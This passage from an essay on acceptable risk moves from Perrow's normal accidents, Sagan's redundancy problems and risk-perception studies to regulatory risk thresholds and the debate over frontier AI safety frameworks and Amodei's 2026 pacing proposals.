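The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better models and more safeguards will not eliminate accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if small failures can interact in ways that its operators neither expect nor immediately understand, and tightly coupled if one step quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. He argued that such systems are bound to have serious accidents occasionally, even if everyone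 is competent and careful.

Three Mile Island was Charles Perrow's main example in *Normal Accidents*. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They also misread other instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Each problem was fairly ordinary, but together they were very hard to understand in the time available.

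Perrow thought such systems also need contradictory kinds of management. People on the spot must be able to improvise because the systems are complex, but tight coupling requires strict central control so that everyone responds quickly and in the same way. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because the likely accidents outweighed the benefits.

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to be safer than Perrow's theory predicted. They observed air traffic controllers, the operators of an electrical grid and the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. Carrier crews launch and land jets seconds apart on a crowded deck, and many of the sailors are young and will soon leave the ship, yet serious accidents are rare.

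The researchers attributed this to constant training, several people watching each critical step, and rewards for reporting mistakes. To handle the conflict that Perrow described, the crews follow the normal hierarchy in quiet periods but shift authority under pressure to whoever knows most. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Researchers call such groups high-reliability organisations.

These cases show that good organisation can make dangerous work much safer, but they are weaker evidence against Perrow's main claim. Nancy Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that a carrier crew can usually wave off a landing and try again, so the system is less tightly coupled than it looks. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so we don't know how many others followed similar practices and failed. And carrier crews learn from thousands of landings, while an extinction-level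 gamble would allow no such practice.

The three accidents described earlier do not fit Perrow's theory very well either. In each case people had received a fairly specific warning, so no unexpected combination of small faults was needed. Perrow himself did not count Challenger as a normal accident. He could still reply that some organisations will always ignore warnings, but that is a different theory, about management and incentives.

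Unavoidable accidents can also be rare. A system that fails once in a million years will fail eventually if people run it long enough. For someone deciding whether to accept a catastrophic gamble, the accident rate matters more than whether accidents are unavoidable, and Perrow's theory does not provide that rate.

### When extra safeguards add danger

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backups, so high-reliability theory should have applied there if it applied anywhere. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found many more close calls than he had expected.

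The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, as a backup. If contact with the station was lost, the bomber's crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968, a bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed both the station and the bomber, and commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

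In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan describes three ways extra safeguards can backfire. The first is that a new safeguard can introduce a fault that defeats the rest. Engineers at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates under the core as a late safety measure. In 1966, a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Guards at a nuclear site pose a similar problem, because any one of them might help a thief. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that outsiders try to break in, each guard independently misses them 10% of the time, and each guard has a 0.1% chance of turning traitor and letting thieves in. The annual chance of a theft is then approximately:

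| Guards | Outsiders succeed | A guard betrays the site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.3% | 0.305% |

The second guard more than halves the risk, but the third increases it. At that point, better screening would help more than hiring another guard.

The second problem is that people may take less care when they know someone else is also checking. A lone inspector who catches 90% of faults misses 10%. If two inspectors each relax and catch only 70%, together they miss 9% even when their mistakes are independent, so adding the second inspector barely helps. If they each catch only 60%, they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful inspector working alone.

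Third, people may use the extra protection to justify taking more risk. In an experiment in Munich, only some taxis in a fleet received anti-lock brakes. Those taxis had no fewer accidents overall, and observers found that their drivers drove more aggressively. NASA managers similarly accepted damage to the first O-ring partly because they believed the second would hold.

Safety checks can also create risks. Technicians tested the seals on the space shuttle's boosters by pumping air between the two rings in each joint. NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch so that the protective putty in the joint could not hide a leak. But the stronger test tended to blow holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the first ring. The Presidential Commission found problems with the rings between booster segments on 14% of flights after the weaker test and on 56% after the stronger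 one. Other things changed between those flights, so the test may not explain the whole increase, but the joints near the nozzle showed a similar pattern.

Flight 855 had a related problem. Until September 1981, Eastern had inspected its magnetic probes about every 90 flight-hours. The engine's manufacturer then recommended inspecting them about every 25 hours because engines had been failing in flight. Checking more often gave mechanics more chances to catch a worn engine, but also to leave out a seal. They often checked all three engines on the same night.

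Sagan does not claim that backups usually make things worse. At Fukushima, one more generator in a dry building, with dry switchgear and connections to the other units, might have prevented the meltdowns. Designers judging a proposed safeguard need to estimate how many accidents it would prevent, how many it could cause and how people would behave once they had it. If they add the safeguard to their calculation and change nothing else, they estimate only the accidents it would prevent.

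## What people accept in surveys and what regulators permit

The rate at which reactors melt down doesn't determine what rate is acceptable. In the 1960s, engineers began trying to infer an acceptable level of risk from the dangers people already tolerated. Psychologists later asked people directly what level of risk they would accept, and regulators have set numerical limits for some industries.

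### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, published a comparison of everyday risks in *Science*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits him with formalising the first frameworks for analysing the risks of nuclear technology. For each activity, Starr estimated the number of deaths per hour of exposure and compared it with the benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit of activities people chose, such as skiing, by what they spent on them, and the benefit of those they had little choice about, such as using electric power, by the contribution to their income.

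For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. The accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. Disease killed about one person per million hours of life, and many sports had surprisingly similar death rates.

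Starr's method assumes that society has already found a nearly ideal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Death rates can't show that it has, since people may drive dangerous cars only because nobody sells safer ones they can afford. Harry Otway and Jerome Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the method used.

### Dread and control

In a study published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to estimate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants also said how much safer each one needed to be, or how much riskier it could be, for the risk to be acceptable.

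Survey respondents thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that existing risks are acceptable. Existing risks were only weakly related to benefits, but respondents accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities, as Starr would have predicted. They also tolerated more risk from activities that were voluntary, familiar, or felt controllable.

In later work, Slovic and colleagues found that two qualities, unfamiliarity and dread, explained much of how people saw risks. Dread combined lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential for catastrophe and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The more people dreaded a technology, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths more closely, put it 20th.

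The League members expected nuclear power to kill few people in an ordinary year but a great many in a disastrous one, so they had not simply overestimated the death toll. A risk of extinction from AI would presumably rank high on dread too, since most people have no control over it. But these studies measured attitudes in small groups of Americans and do not give a cutoff for acceptable extinction risk.

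### Staking everything in the laboratory

Experimenters cannot expose volunteers to a real catastrophe, so they use gambles with small sums. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth ten cents per 1,000. Participants chose between a safer gamble and a riskier one, which offered larger gains but a higher chance of losing every point. About half of them could lose nothing by choosing the safer gamble. For the rest, the chance of losing everything was 1 in 10,000 with the safer gamble and 15 in 10,000 with the riskier one.

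The reported statistics imply that about 56% chose the safer gamble when it carried no risk of total loss. When both gambles carried that risk, about 69% chose the riskier one. The tiny risk in the safer gamble should have made little difference, because it reduced the expected total of someone with 7,000 points by only 0.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the riskier gamble. People seem to have noticed whether there was a risk of losing everything but not how large it was. Their choices were also similar whether they had 3,000 or 7,000 points to lose.

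In a second experiment, with 485 people, Perfors and Van Dam made total loss ten times as likely, so the safer gamble had a much higher expected value. A slight majority still preferred the riskier gamble when both could lose everything. People often defend a dangerous AI project by pointing out that stopping it would be dangerous too. That can be a good argument if the two dangers are similar in size, but these results suggest it may persuade people even when one danger is 15 times the other.

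In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 participants each make 100 choices between a safe gamble and a risky one. The safe gamble gave a 50% chance of winning a penny. The risky one gave a 47.5% chance of winning ten pence and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could win nothing more. Players who went extinct kept their earlier winnings in the "keep" version and lost them in the "lose" version.

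In the keep version, a risky choice wins 4.25p more than a safe one on average but has a 5% chance of forfeiting the rest of the game, so it is worth making only when the rest of the game is worth less than 85p. A player maximises expected winnings by playing safe for the first 56 rounds and taking the risk in the last 44, which leaves a 10% chance of surviving to the end. In the lose version, the best strategy by the same measure is to take risks early, when there is little to lose, and become more careful as the winnings grow.

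| | Keep version | Lose version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 90 | 67 |
| Would survive with the best strategy | 10% | 67% |
| Actually survived | 23% | 57% |

Players were more cautious than the expected-value maximiser in the keep version, but in the lose version the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They understood that the two versions called for different play, since about 47% made a risky choice halfway through the keep version, compared with about 10% in the lose version.

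We can infer little from the experiment about how much risk people would accept for humanity. The players knew the exact probabilities, risked only their own money and carried on with their lives afterwards. It is also unclear which version of the experiment is more like human extinction, because that depends on whether past achievements would keep their value if nobody were left.

### What polls about AI measure

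Surveys about AI and extinction mostly ask how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, and he objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger.

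Estimates depend heavily on who answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people a similar question before and after a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median answer rose from 40–60% before the talk to 60–80% after it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and that their question asked people to assume AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

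None of these figures measures how much risk people would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may think AI is worth it, or may think even one in a million is too much. A survey about acceptable risk would have to describe the benefits and what would happen if developers waited, then ask people for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept.

Peng Liu and colleagues showed 499 people scenarios with different rates of traffic deaths and asked whether the risk was acceptable. By comparing the answers for human-driven and self-driving cars, they concluded that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. This method would be harder to use for extinction risk, because people have no familiar rate to compare it with.

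Some polls about AI ask about trade-offs, which is closer to asking what people would accept. Public First polled Americans for the news site Politico in September 2026. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk for the sake of American leadership. Of those polled, 48% supported pausing the development of more advanced systems, and 31% wanted to continue. The risk that AI would destroy humanity was moderate or higher according to 63%, so some of them apparently did not support a pause.

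In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and safety researchers made up 9% of the sample.

Other polls show broad support for caution but don't measure how much risk people would accept. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

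### Why an accepted risk may still be unjustified

Even a perfect survey would show only whether people are willing to accept a risk, not whether the risk is acceptable. People may accept a risk because they don't know about it, because they can't afford to avoid it or because someone else decided for them. A miner who takes a dangerous job to feed a family has accepted the danger, but that does not excuse an employer who could have made the mine safer cheaply. The way a choice is presented can also change people's answers, as in Perfors and Van Dam's experiments.

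A majority vote has a similar limitation, because if 60% of people would accept a 1% chance of extinction, the other 40% would still face it without having consented. People can also be wrong to reject a risk. If a country closes its nuclear plants out of dread and burns coal instead, air pollution may kill more people than the plants would have. Surveys are still useful evidence, because a decision about everyone's survival should consider what people value. But somebody also has to check whether people's beliefs about the danger are accurate and whether the benefits reach those at risk.

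### Britain's three bands

Regulators have to decide whether to permit a dangerous activity even when the public disagrees. Many use a risk-acceptance criterion, a stated rule for deciding whether a risk is low enough. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three bands according to a person's chance of being killed by an activity in a year:

- Unacceptable: above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public. The activity must normally stop or become safer, whatever its benefits.
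- Tolerable: between these limits and one in a million. People may have to live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if those responsible keep reducing it.
- Broadly acceptable: below about one in a million. Regulators do not usually demand further measures.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports the same two limits for the public in Britain's nuclear industry, per year of a plant's operation.

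British employers must also reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100 people. Over 40 years, that comes to 0.04 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £80,000. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the owner must be prepared to spend up to £800,000.

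This duty would be extremely demanding if applied to extinction. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, worth £16 billion at the same value per life, before allowing for any disproportion.

Limits on individual risk do not prevent large accidents, so Britain's safety regulator has also suggested that, at any single major industrial site, the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than one in 5,000 a year. The Netherlands has used a stricter guideline for hazardous plants, which limits the chance of an accident killing ten or more people to one in 100,000 a year. The limit becomes 100 times lower with each tenfold increase in deaths, so for 100 or more deaths it is one in ten million a year.

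### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. *Affirmative safety* (2024) explains in a footnote that the 0.1% is a share of other risks, not a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident. Accidents of all kinds kill about one American in 2,000 each year, so the goal limits the risk to about one in two million a year. A separate goal limits deaths from cancer.

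American reactor designs must also have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years of operation. If the world's roughly 400 reactors all only just met that limit, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years.

For airliners, the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set an overall limit of one accident caused by system failures per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this overall limit equally among them.

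### Why the numbers need a common unit

The aircraft limit and the limit on core damage apply to different events over different periods, so the 100,000-fold difference between the numbers does not mean that the aircraft limit is 100,000 times as strict.

| Limit | Event | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | One exposed person dies | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British limit for large accidents | An accident at one site kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year |
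| US goal for people near reactors | A reactor accident promptly kills an average person nearby | about 1 in 2 million per year |
| US limit for reactor cores | A reactor's core is damaged, even if nobody dies | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Airliner limit | One type of catastrophic failure occurs | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |

An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each just meeting the limit, has about a one in 3,300 chance of such a failure each year. That is three times the annual limit for core damage. For a passenger who flies 50 hours a year, the risk is about one in 200,000. Even these annual figures are not fully comparable, because a plane crash may kill hundreds of people while core damage may kill nobody.

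The choice of unit matters even more for AI. If a company promised that the chance of catastrophe was below one in a million, it would have to say whether it meant per request, per model or per year. At one in a million per request, a service that handled a billion requests a day could cause an average of 1,000 catastrophes a day. A limit per model would allow the total risk to grow with every new model and every new company.

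Regulators also cannot simply apply their existing limits to extinction. A one in 10,000 annual chance of extinction would put each person's risk exactly at Britain's limit for the public, yet it would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. Extending the limits for large accidents does not give a clear answer either. If the British limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would permit a one in 800 billion annual chance of killing eight billion people. The Dutch formula would permit only about one in 64 billion trillion. Kent's suggested limit for colliders, one in a thousand trillion a year, lies between them. The British and Dutch figures differ by a factor of about 80 billion because both rules are being applied to an event far larger than the accidents they were written for.

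### How AI companies decide what is acceptable

Companies that build the most advanced AI rarely state a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. They mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. Companies can test for such abilities, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe.

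A capability threshold does not measure how much risk remains after precautions are taken. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration combines the chance that a medical device malfunctions, the chance that the malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed. An equivalent estimate for AI would combine how often people would try to misuse a dangerous ability, how often the safeguards would fail and how many people would be harmed. Risk thresholds would make that reasoning explicit, though *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* does not recommend using them as the only criterion.

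Some companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. This is reasonable for a model that provides only information already available in any library. It works less well when companies compare their models with competitors' models. If a rule lets each new release add 10% to the existing risk, companies that all follow it could nearly double the total risk in seven releases and raise it more than tenfold in 25.

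Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, signatories must normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead only if it is.

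The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get around. Unlike the margin on a bridge, this margin doesn't have to be a ratio of two measured quantities. A company might act when a model scores 20% on a test because it thinks danger begins at 50%, but if the test measures the wrong ability, the 30-point gap provides little protection. The Code leaves companies to propose and justify the numbers.

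*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have had much better frameworks by using practices that already existed.

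Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them. Most also left important steps, such as pausing development, to their own discretion, and had little or no process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that written commitments may not match what companies do. They also based the criteria on a framework that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had helped write. Someone with different standards might give different scores, but anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum risk.

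These documents are starting to have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague promises are harder to break, so fining companies only for breaking their own rules could encourage them to promise less.

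*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing a risk, from planning to reducing it, but does not propose solutions. It distinguishes problems on which scientists disagree, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but have not done it. According to the review, organisations are supposed to set criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before they analyse the risk, as Kent recommended for colliders.

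The definition of risk affects which losses count. Ziosi and colleagues contrast a general international standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with safety standards, which define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general definition, a company could count both falling behind a competitor and deaths outside the company as risks.

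### Amodei's proposals and the position in late 2026

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation based on five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development.

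Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He opposes stopping or pausing development, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits.

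Amodei is right that the probability is not fixed, which the doubling gamble leaves out. But at some point a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. "Very small" could describe one in 100 or one in a billion. Safety work that cut a 10% risk of extinction to 1% would be an enormous improvement, but it would still leave 80 million expected deaths. British law requires companies to keep reducing a risk, as Amodei recommends, but British regulators also have a numerical limit above which an activity must normally stop.

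In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says the government should be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public", because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. He thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable, because the science of measuring these risks is so immature.

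Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

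Lifland supports waiting periods but estimates that these would not delay dangerous AI for long:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimates the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. He believes making the risk very small would take many years, and the United States is not that far ahead of China, so he favours pausing as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

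Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

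The waiting period isn't tied to any stated level of risk. A wait makes AI safer only if people use it to find and fix problems, but a company can continue after 14 or 90 days even if no one has done so. Amodei's other proposals, such as outside testing and the power to block a model, would have to prevent that.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with much of the proposed legislation but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This seems to be the main gap in Amodei's essay, because careful work can make today's models safer without showing that the same methods will be enough for much more capable ones.

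Others question whether an AI company should have so much influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the danger worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

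Federal legislation had largely stalled when the second essay appeared. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist. If Congress gives an agency the power to block models that present an unacceptable risk, the law or the agency will have to define "unacceptable" by specifying the event, the period and the highest permitted probability.
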